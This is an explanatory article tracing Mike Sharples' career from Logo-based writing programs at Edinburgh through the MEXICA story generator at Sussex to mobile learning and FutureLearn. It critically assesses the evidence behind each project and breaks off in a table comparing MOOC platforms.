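# Mike Sharples: a career from artificial intelligence at Edinburgh to educational technology at the Open University

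## Who is Mike Sharples, and what did he study at Edinburgh?

Mike Sharples (born 1952) is a British researcher in educational technology, the design and study of tools and systems for teaching and learning. He is an emeritus professor at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. According to his staff profile there, *Prof Mike Sharples*, he has produced over 300 books and papers. Many deal with mobile phones, citizen science and online courses, and have little to do with artificial intelligence. But he started out in an AI department in the late 1970s, building programs to help children write. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and teachers began to ask how computers that can write would affect pupils' writing, Sharples had been working on computers and writing for about four decades.

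That head start is the main reason to look at his career, but it doesn't show whether ideas from that period apply to large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language). The computers he began with could not write an essay. A child's program at the time could put words into slots, and its purpose was to help the child see how the slots worked.

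### His posts

Several of these dates are approximate, and some are missing, because his profiles mostly leave them out.

- 1976: first degree, in computational science, University of St Andrews.
- Late 1970s to 1984: doctoral student, Department of Artificial Intelligence, University of Edinburgh.
- 1984 to the late 1980s: a gap, with no post named in his profiles.
- Late 1980s to at least 1996: School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, University of Sussex.
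- In post by 2003, no start or end date given: professor of educational technology, University of Birmingham, and director of its Centre for Educational Technology and Distance Learning.
- After Birmingham, no dates given: professor of learning sciences, University of Nottingham, and director of its Learning Sciences Research Institute.
- After Nottingham, no start date given: professor of educational technology at the Open University, where he was also academic lead for the course platform FutureLearn.
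- By November 2023: emeritus professor, Open University.

The early dates rest partly on memory. More than thirty years later, Sharples told the teacher and writer Leon Furze that he started his doctorate in "the late 1970s" and was at Sussex in "the late 1980s" (*Interview with Mike Sharples*). Written evidence is firmer where it exists. The only firm date between the doctorate and Sussex is the publication of a book in 1985. *An Account of Writing as Creative Design*, a 1996 book chapter, still gives a Sussex address for him. Mediamatic's undated profile, *Mike Sharples*, describes him at Birmingham, leading a research group of some 30 staff and postgraduates with money from Microsoft and from a European research programme that ran from 1998 to 2002. The podcast Online Learning Legends introduced him as emeritus in an interview recorded in November 2023.

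### The department, and what it did with Logo

In *Edinburgh AI Dept*, Alan Bundy (1983) described Edinburgh's department of artificial intelligence as the only one in any university. Bundy, who directed its research on mathematical reasoning, was writing partly to advertise the department, but it was indeed unusual. It was also small. Jim Howe, its head from 1977 to 1996, counted four academic staff before government money arrived in 1983.

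Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, traces the department to a research group that Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, set up in a flat in 1963. Two colleagues from Cambridge joined him, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, and the three soon disagreed about what the subject was for. Michie wanted principles for building intelligent robots. The other two thought that a program which imitates a piece of thinking might give new theoretical insight into how people think. The quarrel became known to the Science Research Council, their main funder, which asked Sir James Lighthill to review the field. His report of 1973 was harsh about basic research in robotics and language processing, and British academics lost confidence in AI for about ten years. Edinburgh kept its research going but reorganised it, and the Department of Artificial Intelligence dates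 in that form from 1974. (Most of this is one insider's account. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), who have since written their own short history, lean heavily on Howe for the chronology.)

Sharples arrived at the department a few years into the lean period. Children's learning was one of its main lines of research, along with automated reasoning, the modelling of human thought and the theory of computation, so his thesis on children's writing fitted in with its work.

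Much of the department's work was symbolic AI, which uses rules and structures that people write or specify and can inspect. In Bundy's own field, for example, a program has to solve an equation in which the unknown appears twice. Trying every legal step of algebra would take far too long, so the program uses a strategy that a person might use, choosing steps that bring the two occurrences closer together so that they can perhaps be merged. Anyone can find that strategy in the program, change or remove it, and see how the answers change. Decades later Sharples was still defending such programs on these grounds. He told Furze that a symbolic story generator can help a student of writing much as a weather model helps a forecaster, because one can remove a part and see how the output changes, which nobody can do with a human brain.

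The programming language Logo gave children the same openness. Wally Feurzeig, Seymour Papert and Cynthia Solomon created it in Massachusetts in the late 1960s. They based it on LISP, which AI researchers used to handle lists of symbols, and Feurzeig took the name from the Greek for "word". In the 1970s the main centres of Logo research were the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under Papert, and Edinburgh, under Howe.

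Most people who remember Logo remember the turtle, a pointer on a screen or a small robot on the floor that draws a line as it moves. The child types an instruction and the turtle carries it out at once:

`repeat 4 [forward 50 right 90]`

The turtle draws a square by moving forward fifty units and turning a right angle, four times. The child can then store these instructions under the name "square" and use the new word in other instructions, such as those for drawing a house or a row of houses. Bundy explained that this appeals to children because they need very little typing and only a small part of the language to start, and they see the result as a movement. They can therefore be inventive with a computer before they can handle the abstract ideas behind it.

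The Edinburgh group also worked in special education. Bundy mentions a touch-screen system that taught non-readers how to tackle unfamiliar words, a program that diagnosed the spelling problems of dyslexic children, and a set of programs with which deaf children rearranged text in order to use language more expressively. That last project sounds closest to what Sharples was doing. The most striking story is about an autistic boy who found that he could communicate with a turtle and then, according to Bundy, used language spontaneously for the first time. This may well be true, but it is a single case from the department's own publicity, which doesn't mention what else changed in his life in those months. Howe reports that a small firm, licensed in 1981 to make the Edinburgh Turtle, sold over 1,000 of them to British schools, 100 of which went to special schools under a government scheme.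 The sales are easier to check than the boy's story, but they show only that schools wanted turtles, not what pupils learned from them.

### The doctoral work

Logo can handle words as easily as it handles turtles, and this is the side of it that bears on writing.

Children speak in well-formed sentences years before they can explain what a verb is, and they hardly need to know this to speak. Writing is harder for them because a writer has to look at a sentence, judge it and try another. A child who has never thought of a sentence as having parts has little to go on except the teacher's corrections.

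Researchers had given this little attention. In his review of the field, *Psychology, Writing and Computers*, James Hartley, a psychologist at Keele, quotes a count showing that of 504 pre-1963 studies of writing in a standard bibliography, only two dealt even indirectly with how adolescents write. That began to change in the 1970s, but classrooms changed more slowly. British surveys from 1978 to 1982, when Sharples was working on his doctorate, reported that junior school pupils spent too much time copying from textbooks and worksheets, and that they came to think of neatness as the main test of good work.

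Sharples published a paper on his alternative, "A computer based language workshop", in 1980 and submitted his thesis, *Cognition, computers and creative writing*, in 1984. The thesis describes a scheme for teaching creative writing that takes account of a child's developing mental abilities. The scheme begins with exploration, giving the child the means to play with language and to find out enough about its concepts and processes to take some control over later learning. It teaches how language works early, on the assumption that this will make later learning more deliberate, whereas a teacher who waits to mark the faults in a finished story leaves that understanding until after the writing.

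A short Logo program by someone else makes the idea easier to picture. O'Sullivan, in *Random Poetry*, published a generator of spring poems that builds each line with a single instruction:

`(sentence article adjective noun verb)`

Each of the four names after "sentence" stands for a small procedure that picks one word at random from a list. Here are the lists, with two lines that the program could produce:

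| Slot | Words to choose from | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| article | The, A | The | A |
| adjective | singing, vibrant, green, colourful, new | green | new |
| noun | brightness, light, love, daffodil, snowdrop, nest, bird, life | bird | brightness |
| verb | sings, builds, grows, changes, springs | sings | builds |

With two articles, five adjectives, eight nouns and five verbs, the program can make 2 × 5 × 8 × 5 = 400 different lines. Each poem has five lines, so it can make about ten trillion poems. It has no way to distinguish a dull line, such as "The green bird sings", from a rather good one, such as "A new brightness builds".

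The teaching starts when a child changes the lists. If the child adds "orange" to the adjectives, the program will eventually produce "A orange bird sings". If the child adds "birds" to the nouns, it will produce "The green birds sings". Any native speaker of eight or nine can hear that these are wrong, but to prevent them the child has to work out why. Fixing the second takes some effort, because the nouns and verbs each need separate singular and plural lists, and the program must draw from lists that match. The child has then worked out that a verb agrees with its subject, without a teacher having stated the rule. Other sentences, such as "The singing nest sings", are grammatical but silly, so a sentence must need more than the right order of parts to make sense.

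Some accounts suggest that children do learn this from such programs. *Sengen*, a guide to a Logo sentence generator, recalls that children at first see no link between the programming and their school grammar, but many later exclaim, "So this is why they call words nouns and verbs!" In his book *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert similarly described schoolchildren who explored sentence structure while programming "computer poetry".

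It's a charming and plausible moment, but it's a long way from there to better stories, which a scheme for creative writing has to produce. A child can know exactly why "birds sings" is wrong and still have nothing to write about. Or the knowledge might help only with errors a teacher would have corrected anyway. Somebody has to look at what the children write afterwards, and the usual method of a doctoral project, in which one researcher works closely with a few children, has well-known limits for this.

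If the children's stories improve over a couple of terms, the programs may not be the cause. The children are also older, an interested adult has spent hours talking to them about language, and a classroom computer was a novelty around 1980. A second group given the same adult and the same hours but no computer would control for most of this. It would also help if the people marking the stories did not know which group each came from, or which were written first. Even then, a handful of children may not resemble the rest. Hartley and a colleague once studied 88 highly productive academic psychologists and found large differences in how they wrote. Some were anxious and others keen, and only some worked through an article section by section. If writers in one profession vary that much, six or ten schoolchildren are a weak basis for a claim about children in general.

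Small studies have their uses, as two examples in Hartley's review show. In Britain in the 1970s, James Britton and his colleagues examined about 2,000 essays by pupils aged eleven to eighteen. From these they could tell what kinds of writing schools asked for and how often, but not how pupils had composed their sentences. In the United States, Janet Emig could study that process because she interviewed eight students and had one of them think aloud while writing. She also learned that her students much preferred personal writing and did more of it at home, which she could not have learned from school essays. A classroom trial of a teaching scheme is more like Emig's study. It can show whether children can work the programs at all, what they notice, and where they get stuck or bored, which a designer needs to know before anyone pays for a larger trial. The larger trial is needed to measure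 how much the scheme improves writing in general.

Sharples published a 167-page book with the same title as his thesis, *Cognition, computers, and creative writing* (1985). It appeared in a series on cognitive science, the study of thinking that combines psychology, computing, linguistics and philosophy. Edinburgh already brought these fields together in its School of Epistemics, through which the AI department taught a postgraduate degree with the linguists, philosophers and psychologists. Sussex went further and put people from these fields into one school. Sharples told Furze it was "a fascinating, amazing department", full of people studying creativity in computers and in humans. There he turned from teaching children to write to studying how people in general write.

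## How did he explain writing at Sussex, and how did MEXICA test the idea?

Sussex's School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences was well suited to using AI to study minds. In 1989 Sharples, David Hogg, Chris Hutchison, Steve Torrance and David Young published *Computers and Thought*, a textbook that introduced beginners to AI as part of cognitive science. In his own research, Sharples wanted to know what people do, minute by minute, when they write.

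### Writing as design

In the 1996 chapter, and at book length in *How We Write* (1999), Sharples explained why he thought writing was more like architecture than chess. Psychologists at the time mostly described it as problem solving, as in chess, where a player has a fixed goal and can judge a move by whether it helps to reach it. A writer has far too many possible next sentences, has no test for the best one, and often discovers what the problem was only while solving it. Architects tend to seize on one simple idea early and build the design around it, and William Faulkner said his stories usually began with a single idea, memory or mental picture.

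The central term is constraint, which covers anything that narrows what a writer might write next, such as the task, the genre or the writer's own knowledge. Sharples argued that writers can't do without it. Anyone can put words into slots, as the Edinburgh programs did, and produce sentences like "A pink rainbow flooded into my cup of steaming coffee", which is grammatical and probably new, but it takes constraints to make a sentence suit a purpose.

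Sharples drew on the work of Margaret Boden, a Sussex colleague, to explain creativity. She considered an idea creative for a person if it was valuable and that person could not have had it before, even if others had. In her account, each kind of thinking has organising principles, which together form a "conceptual space". A writer can test the limits of a space, as Dickens did when he used seven adjectives in a row to describe Scrooge, or transform it by dropping or reversing one of its principles.

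Sharples' best example comes from an experienced writer who thought aloud while planning a short story called "A Night at Luigi's". Luigi owns a restaurant and wants his customers to talk about it. The writer runs through what normally happens when somebody orders wine: the customer tastes it and sends it back if it's bad. He sees no story in that, so he reverses a condition, and the wine goes back although it is good. Then he substitutes one person for another, and Luigi tastes the wine and takes it away. He now has a plot in which Luigi impresses his customers by publicly rejecting his own wine.

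Sharples calls these moves "negation" and "substitution". The writer only talks about wine, and may simply have been looking for something odd to happen. Sharples suggested teaching such moves to writers, which would be a good way to test whether they help people come up with better plots.

In Sharples' account, a writer alternates between engagement, producing text as one idea calls up the next, and reflection, stopping to reread, think and plan. Reflecting on the text produced during engagement gives the writer new constraints for the next stretch. A cycle may last for one sentence or a whole draft.

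The psychologists Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had already described something similar. In knowledge telling, writers put things down as they come to mind, like the seven-year-old Sharples quotes, whose story runs on through a sale, some dinner money, a toy rabbit and bedtime. In knowledge transforming, writers go back and forth between what they want to say and how to say it, and each changes the other. Scardamalia and Bereiter associated knowledge telling mainly with novices. Sharples treated the two as phases of a single process, so an accomplished novelist who writes a scene as it comes to mind is also telling knowledge, but with better constraints. He also allowed for areas of knowledge beyond content and rhetoric, and for reflection that includes daydreaming as well as analysis.

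In *Computer Support for the Rhythms of Writing* (1994), Sharples argues that the phases have to alternate because nobody can write and think about the writing at once. In the standard model at the time, by Linda Flower and John Hayes, writers handled many demands more or less simultaneously. To support his view, Sharples asks readers to write about their morning while reciting the nine times table. They will find themselves switching between the two. The demonstration works, but it doesn't prove his claim. Reciting and writing both need words, so they would interfere with each other even if a writer could plan the next paragraph while finishing this one.

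He also drew on a study by Luuk van Waes, who recorded 40 people writing short reports and sorted them into five profiles, from those who planned first and revised little to those who hardly paused. Sharples redescribed all five as different rhythms of engagement and reflection. He could probably have redescribed any other profile in the same way, so the study illustrates his account but doesn't really test it.

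### The Writer's Assistant

Sharples and his colleagues used early versions of the account to design the Writer's Assistant, a program for people who write complex documents at work. It had an ideas organiser for linking notes into a network, a structure editor for the outline, and a plain text editor. Writers could start in any of them and move to the others.

The hard part was turning a network, which has no beginning or end, into a draft. In *A Comparison of Algorithms for Hypertext Notes Network Linearisation* (1994), Sharples, Clutterbuck and Goodlet describe a method in which each link has a label, such as "argues for" or "example", and a priority. The program begins with an opening note. It then repeatedly follows the highest-priority unused link from any note already in the draft, and inserts the new note directly after the one it is linked from. This puts the main line of argument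 in early and adds minor comments later, beside the points they comment on.

In a test of the program, twelve people at the university each wrote about twenty sentences on cards, on topics such as whether to sell the car and cycle to work. They joined the cards with labelled arrows and then put them in order by hand. Two markers rated the organisation of each version out of five. Random orders averaged 1.46, the program's 3.42 and the writers' own 4.46. Without the labels, the program's orders averaged 3.54, so the labels made no real difference. Sharples and colleagues argued that the program would be more useful for networks of hundreds of notes, but these experiments didn't test networks that large.

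In 2022 Sharples told Furze that the Writer's Assistant "never got very far", for "various reasons" that he didn't list. In 1994 he had raised the worry that word processors made it tempting to tinker with the last sentence instead of writing the next one. Some teachers had students turn down the brightness of their screens to prevent this. The Writer's Assistant showed three views of the same document, which gave writers more opportunities to interrupt their drafting, and this may be one reason it didn't get further.

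### How MEXICA makes a story

People can write well in spite of their software, so a writing tool is a weak test of a theory of writing. A program that composes by itself is a stronger test, because somebody has to specify every step. Sharples set up doctoral projects on story generation and recruited Rafael Pérez y Pérez, who built MEXICA for his 1999 doctorate at Sussex. Sharples contributed the account of writing, much of it assembled from other people's work, and Pérez y Pérez turned it into a working program. Pérez y Pérez has continued the work in Mexico ever since. He told Fitch, in *The Computational and the Cognitive-Social*, that colleagues at his first university there wanted him to do something more "normal", and that the university did not renew his contract after five years.

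The MEXICA program produces outlines of stories about the Mexicas, usually known as the Aztecs. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples describe how it works in *MEXICA* (2001). The user first supplies a list of possible actions and a few earlier stories, written as sequences of actions such as "Hunter kidnapped Princess" and "Hunter wounded Farmer". Each action has conditions and consequences. For example, a character must already feel hostile before attacking another. Afterwards the victim hates the attacker, and the victim's life is at risk.

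After each action in the earlier stories, MEXICA stores the resulting pattern of feelings and dangers, without the characters' names, and what the characters did next. It also stores each complete story and a record of how its tension rose and fell.

MEXICA represents feelings as numbers on scales. One scale runs from friendly love to hate, another covers romantic love, and the user can define a third. Tension comes from a fixed list of situations: a murder, a threat to someone's life or health, captivity, potential danger, two people in love with the same person, or one person with clashing feelings about another. The program keeps a separate record for each character, covering only the events where that character was present. If a farmer tries to kill a knight in the market and the knight beats him, a princess who arrives after the attack sees only the beating. She may then punish the knight,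 who will resent it.

During engagement, MEXICA looks for a stored pattern that matches a character's current record and retrieves the actions that followed it in the earlier stories. It filters out any that break the current constraints and picks one of the rest at random. If nothing matches exactly, it accepts a pattern that contains the current record plus a few extra elements. If that fails too, it drops some of the less relevant feelings and tensions from the record and tries again. No character has a goal at this stage, and there is no overall plot. Most earlier story generators instead started from a goal, such as rescuing a princess, and found the steps to it.

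After three actions, or when it gets stuck, the program switches to reflection. It checks whether each action was possible. If the princess has cured a knight who was never hurt, it inserts an event in which he twists his foot, and perhaps another to bring them to the same place. It compares the story with earlier ones, and if they are too alike, it allows only less common actions in the next round. It also compares their tension. If the princess has gone to market, bought a blanket and met a knight, nothing has gone wrong yet, so for a while the filters allow only actions that raise the tension. If engagement found no match, reflection looks for an earlier story containing the same last action and uses the action that followed it. At the end, the program adds a few explanations of motive and replaces each action with wording the user wrote for it.

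In one of the resulting stories, a princess loves a jaguar knight and admires an artist. The knight kidnaps the artist for a ransom of cacao beans and quetzal feathers. This gives the princess clashing feelings, since she loves the knight but hates what he did. She goes to the forest and attacks him, putting his life at risk. He wounds her and runs away. She frees the artist by cutting the rope, then dies of her injuries.

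Montfort and Pérez y Pérez (2023), in *Computational Models for Understanding Narrative*, show what engagement and reflection each contribute to a story from a later version of MEXICA. The user starts the story with an eagle knight kidnapping a lady. Engagement adds three actions, in which she insults him, he wounds her, and she attacks him. When engagement finds no further match, reflection inserts an event in which she injures him. Engagement still finds no match, so the program ends the story by resolving what remains. Both characters recover, the knight goes away and the lady escapes. The program's report describes the knight's curing of himself as unconvincing, but gives the story 95 out of 100 and calls it "wonderful".

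### What readers thought

For the 2001 paper, fifty people from twelve countries, nearly all graduates, rated seven stories online on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). MEXICA produced four: one from the full program, one from engagement alone, and a "flat" counterpart to each, for which the researchers kept the tension low. Two came from older story generators, MINSTREL and GESTER. A person wrote the seventh as an outline in the same stilted style.

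| Story | Flow | Structure | Content | Suspense | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEXICA, full program | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Human outline | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| MINSTREL | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| MEXICA, full program, flat | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| MEXICA, engagement only | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| MEXICA, engagement only, flat | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
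| GESTER | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The story about the princess and the artist is in the top row. It beat or equalled the human outline on every measure, though the human was working in a contrived format, and Pérez y Pérez and Sharples don't claim that MEXICA writes better than people. They do take the low suspense scores of the flat stories as a sign that the tension mechanism works. That is only half right, because danger didn't produce much suspense in a story that was poorly connected. The engagement-only story had its normal tension and still scored 2.3 for suspense, the same as the flat story from the full program.

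The bigger problem is that the study used only one story from each version of the program. Fifty readers can show roughly how much people like the tale of the princess and the artist, but not how much they would like the program's next story, which could be quite different because the program chooses among actions at random. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples also don't explain how they picked these four stories. Twenty stories from each version, chosen at random, would have been much better evidence, even with fewer readers for each.

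### Does a good outline support the theory?

If a larger trial gave the same scores, it would show that MEXICA needs its reflection phase, but it would not favour Sharples' account of writing over Flower and Hayes', in which writers also review their work. The reflection phase includes the routine that stops characters from being cured of injuries they never had, and on almost any theory of how people write, stories will get worse without it. To favour Sharples' account, a trial would have to test the effect of alternating between engagement and reflection.

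The quality of the stories can't settle it either, because two very different processes can produce equally good stories. Language models already write far more fluently than MEXICA without following any account of how writers work. Pérez y Pérez suggests otherwise in *Can a computer tell a good story?*, an article for school-age readers, where he says that if a program ever writes as well as the best writers, we will know that we understand how humans do it. He and Sharples are more careful in the 2001 paper. They call MEXICA a tool for exploring the account and "not a model of a human writer", although they also hope that the quality of its stories will show the account to be plausible. MEXICA does show that a cycle of this kind can produce a passable outline without starting from a goal, which was not obvious beforehand.

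The program also leaves out much of the theory. It has no counterpart to the notes, sketches and tools that make writing a kind of design. More seriously, it can't reverse a convention, as the writer did at Luigi's. Reflection in MEXICA can only insert events and change which actions get through the filters. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples acknowledge this, explaining that transforming a conceptual space sensibly would need detailed knowledge of the world and of the audience. So the part of the theory that deals with creativity remains untested.

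MEXICA also adds to the theory. Sharples wrote that one idea leads to another by association, but a program needs rules for which associations to follow. Pérez y Pérez chose associations based on the characters' feelings and conflicts, which the 1996 chapter doesn't require. If that choice holds the stories together, much of the credit belongs to him rather than to the cycle.

Bloor (1997) made a different criticism, accepting that writing can be modelled but questioning what the existing models assumed. In *A Cognitive Model of Fiction Writing*, two years before Pérez y Pérez finished his doctorate, he found them inadequate for designing software for fiction writers and built his own. He thought that they generally neglected conscious thought, and that those based on linguistics wrongly treated ideas as existing separately from language. The second complaint applies fairly well to MEXICA,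 which settles the entire plot before producing any wording. In a counterexample from Sharples' own chapter, Gabriel García Márquez knew what he wanted to do in *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, but something was missing until he found the right tone, which was his grandmother's way of telling stories.

Nick Montfort and Pérez y Pérez reasonably answer that a model can be useful without covering everything. Montfort's program, Curveship, takes a fixed plot and varies how a narrator tells it, and they have connected it to MEXICA to see where the two programs' assumptions clash. They add that building a program exposes where a theory is too vague to carry out. This is a good reason to build MEXICA, and I think the vagueness it exposed about association is an important finding, but finding gaps in a theory doesn't confirm it.

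Confirming the idea would require predictions about people, and the later work offers one. In MEXICA-impro, two copies of the program take turns to extend a story, each with its own stock of earlier stories. When the stocks are very similar, the collaboration runs smoothly but the plots are unoriginal. When they are very different, the plots are hard to follow. Partial overlap works best. Montfort and Pérez y Pérez suggest that the same may hold for human co-authors, which researchers could check by pairing writers who have read more or less of the same fiction. Researchers could also test Sharples' cycle by having some writers compose without stopping to reread. If the cycle is right, their stories should contain the kind of error MEXICA makes without reflection, such as curing a character who was never hurt.

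## How did the idea of learning as conversation lead from mobile phones to FutureLearn?

At the University of Birmingham, Sharples took up a theory that treats all learning as conversation, in which people exchange and reconcile descriptions of what they know, with others and with themselves. A writer who stops to reread a draft, for example, is in a sense talking to herself about it. Sharples first applied the theory to people learning with phones and handheld computers. It later shaped FutureLearn, a platform for massive open online courses (MOOCs).

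Sharples took the idea from Birmingham to Nottingham and then to the Open University, developing it with colleagues. *Towards a Task Model for Mobile Learning* (Taylor, Sharples and colleagues, 2006) set out an early version, and the team already included people from all three universities. According to The Open University, he also started the mLearn conferences, which reached their sixth annual meeting in Melbourne in 2007, and was founding president of the International Association for Mobile Learning.

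### Pask's theory, and what it lacked

Sharples, Taylor and Vavoula (2007) give the main statement of the idea of learning as conversation in *A Theory of Learning for the Mobile Age*. They took most of it from Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. Pask thought the important part of learning was that two people find out how the other understands a subject, and adjust their own descriptions of it until they more or less agree. The usual picture of teaching, in which a teacher sends information and a pupil receives it, leaves this out.

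Suppose two children are timing a pendulum. They agree on what to do, then hang a heavier weight on the string, let it go and time ten swings. Diana Laurillard, whose framework Sharples and colleagues adapted, calls this the level of actions. The time stays the same, which surprises the child who expected a heavier weight to swing faster. When the children try to explain what happened, they are at the level of descriptions, and an explanation may lead them back to actions, such as trying a longer string. Pask called one useful check "teachback", in which one child explains the result in her own words and the other listens for differences from what he thinks. A notebook or a diagram helps because both children can point to it.

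A child working alone can do much of this in her head. Pask also had a very broad idea of what can take part in a conversation, which included some computer programs and even political manifestos. That lets designers use one theory for human teachers and for machines. But Sharples and colleagues thought the tutoring programs of the time could manage only the level of actions. Such a program could tell a pupil where to look or what to try next, but it couldn't discuss why, so it had no way to explore a misunderstanding. (Sharples returned to this point once language models could hold such a discussion.)

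They also saw that a theory which treats a person and a phone alike has no place for the person's moral worth. So they turned to Yrjö Engeström's model from activity theory, which grew out of Soviet psychology. The model shows somebody using tools to pursue a goal, within a community that has rules and divides up its work. Sharples and colleagues drew it twice, once for the person as a learner and once as a user of technology. In a museum, for example, the same woman is a visitor learning about paintings by looking and talking, and a user operating a gadget. They could then ask whether the gadget was helping the visitor or getting in her way. They also replaced Engeström's Marxist vocabulary with "control", "context" and "communication", hoping that both software designers and educational theorists would use the new terms.

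This is a useful way to find faults in a design, but it probably doesn't solve the moral problem. They still conclude that agency lies in the system the person and the device form together, and that neither one is in charge of the learning.

### Why movement came before the device

Sharples and colleagues defined mobile learning as "coming to know through conversations across multiple contexts" among people and personal interactive technologies. They started from the learner, who moves between places and topics and comes back to things learned years before, rather than from the obvious definition of mobile learning as learning with a mobile device.

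Part of the reason was a study in which Giasemi Vavoula, one of the three authors, had adults keep diaries of what they learned in everyday life. About 49% of the episodes took place away from home or the person's own office, and 52% involved electronic equipment, which included televisions and fixed phones. One person learned the names of foreign beers while talking to friends in a pub. Another, who wanted to program a video recorder, set up a lesson with the recorder, a television and a friend who understood such things. Nobody had prepared that setting for learning, and a definition based on handheld devices would have excluded it because the recorder was not portable.

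The definition's drawback is that it leaves very little out. A pupil who reads about the Tudors at home, argues about them at school and looks something up on the way would qualify, and Sharples and colleagues allow that even a hammer or an idea can count as a technology for enquiry. The first test they set for their theory was whether it differed significantly from existing theories of classroom, workplace and lifelong learning. It does differ in what it emphasises, but it would be hard to name a kind of learning that it rules out.

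Wali, Winters and Oliver (2008) complained that much research on mobile learning still had too little theory behind it, and that the concept had proved hard to refine. Their alternative also used activity theory but focused on how an activity continues as the learner moves between contexts, a narrower idea that was easier for researchers to look for. Sharples and colleagues had themselves admitted a more damaging problem, that in their theory they had given too little weight to what makes a learning activity valuable and to what teachers, classrooms and institutions contribute. The theory describes how two people come to agree, but they can agree on something false. In the pendulum example, somebody may have to tell the children that they timed it badly.

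They illustrated the theory with a trial from MOBIlearn, a large European project. In December 2004, 28 people walked around two rooms of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence with phones, handheld computers or notebook computers, which they could use to look up the paintings and message each other. The art experts among them criticised the recorded commentary but used it to start arguments about the pictures, which is close to what Pask had in mind. Visitors enjoyed the messaging, although there were never more than eight of them at a time in an otherwise empty museum, where they could have talked in person.

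The phones did worst. Most people who had one kept asking for help and took little notice of the system or the paintings. So the device mattered a great deal, even though the theory treats it as secondary. The analysis also fits the evidence only loosely. The evaluators reported that people with one type of handheld computer, the PDA, found it hard to navigate but responded enthusiastically, yet Sharples and colleagues grouped PDAs with the phones under "no engagement or sharing". For the better devices they list learning about the paintings as "achieved", but the evidence they quote is about enjoyment and use.

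### MyArtSpace

MyArtSpace, a service for schools, gave the idea a larger trial. Pupils often enjoy a museum trip but do little with it afterwards, and the service was meant to solve that problem. Before the visit, the teacher set an open question. At the museum, pupils borrowed phones that let them take photographs, record sounds, write notes and collect ready-made presentations by entering an exhibit's code. They could also see who else had collected the same exhibit. The phone sent everything to a personal web page, and back at school the pupils selected from it to make an online gallery that answered the question.

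Tes' *Mobile galleries* (2006) lists the venues as the D-Day Museum in Portsmouth, the Study Gallery in Poole and Urbis in Manchester. More than 3,000 pupils used the service there in a year. For the final evaluation, *An Evaluation of MyArtSpace* (2007), Sharples, Lonsdale and colleagues followed 23 pupils aged eleven to fourteen and their teachers at one museum in November 2006, using observation, questionnaires, focus groups and interviews. They concluded that MyArtSpace had a positive effect on school museum visits but needed both technical and educational improvements.

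Vavoula and Sharples (2009), in *Meeting the Challenges in Evaluating Mobile Learning*, explain that the team evaluated three levels: whether pupils could use the phones, whether the museum visit connected with the lessons before and after it, and whether museums and schools changed their habits. At each level, the team found out what people expected to happen, observed what did happen, and examined the differences.

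Here is what one class brought back:

| Type of item | Average per group | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 33 | 364 |
| Sound recordings | 11 | 121 |
| Written comments | 7 | 77 |
| Museum presentations | 7 | 75 |
| Total | 58 | 637 |

The phones were clearly easy to use, but pupils did not get through all the items they collected. A teacher estimated that a pupil could deal properly with five to ten items in one lesson after the visit, so one group's 58 items would have taken several lessons. Pupils also could not attach a note to a photograph. Back at school, one asked, "How will I know what this photo is about?" Some pupils had got round this at the museum by photographing an exhibit and then reading its label into the phone.

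Pask's theory helps to explain the trouble. The pupils had a record of what they did but no description of why they did it, which left them little to discuss. Vavoula and Sharples suggest remedies such as limiting the number of items, simplifying the website or persuading teachers to plan a second lesson. The limit might help most, since a pupil who can keep only ten photographs has to decide in the museum what each one is for.

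None of this measures what the pupils learned, so the study is good evidence about the design of the service but weak evidence about its effect on learning. Vavoula and Sharples discuss the problem under the heading "Has anyone learned anything?" and point out that tests suit lessons with goals set in advance, whereas people on their own may follow their curiosity. That is a fair point about a family outing, but on a school trip the teacher has set the question. Someone could have marked the pupils' answers and compared them with answers from classes that made the same visit with worksheets.

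The Personal Inquiry project took the same approach to science. Its nQuire software guided pupils through investigations that they began in class and continued at home or outdoors. In a 2015 paper, Sharples, Eileen Scanlon and nine others reported that teachers and pupils managed to use it in lessons, an after-school club, field trips and homework, but changing the pupils' attitudes to science was much harder.

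### From theory to FutureLearn

The Open University launched FutureLearn as a subsidiary company in October 2013, according to Advance HE. Other MOOC platforms already had huge audiences, but their teaching looked old to Sharples. The slides for his talk *Pedagogy at Scale* (Sharples, 2019) place Khan Academy and Coursera in 2013 beside the Open University's own broadcasts of the 1970s. The alternative was "pedagogy-informed design", which FutureLearn explains in its booklet on the subject as building a platform on an explicit theory of how people learn.

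The theory of learning as conversation affected FutureLearn's design mainly by putting discussion beside each step of a course. Learners can ask a question about a video right next to it, whereas on many platforms they have to leave the video and go to a separate forum. This gives them something in common that they can all point to, which Pask thought a conversation needed. Learners can also follow particular people and filter the comments, and moderators monitor the comments.

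FutureLearn kept little of the other half of the 2007 definition, the movement between contexts. People could take a course on a phone, and a quarter of the learners on one large English course did, but the course was the same wherever they were.

Sharples expected conversation to benefit from having more participants. A telephone network becomes more useful with each new subscriber because there is one more person to call, while a lecture doesn't improve as more people watch it. In a 2015 keynote, according to the University of West London's report, he applied this "network effect" to online discussion. If a course is large enough, someone on it has probably overcome the same difficulty you are having, or has done the job the lecturer is describing.

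But people can read only a limited number of comments. The first video of that English course, which the British Council ran in May 2015 for 270,000 learners, drew 65,000 comments. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 180 hours. Sharples was already worried about overload in the keynote, where he gave the example of a video with 17,000 comments. The additions he proposed in 2019 included peer mentoring and small-group tutoring, which would put learners in groups small enough for people to answer each other. That suggests the benefits of scale run out fairly early, unless the software is very good at matching people.

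### Did the comments help?

Sharples' slides compare three platforms using figures from before March 2015. A "learner" is someone who registered and then visited the course at least once.

| Measure | FutureLearn | Coursera | edX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average registrations per course | 12,753 | 87,000 | 52,605 |
| Registrants who became learners | 53% | 54% | 65% |
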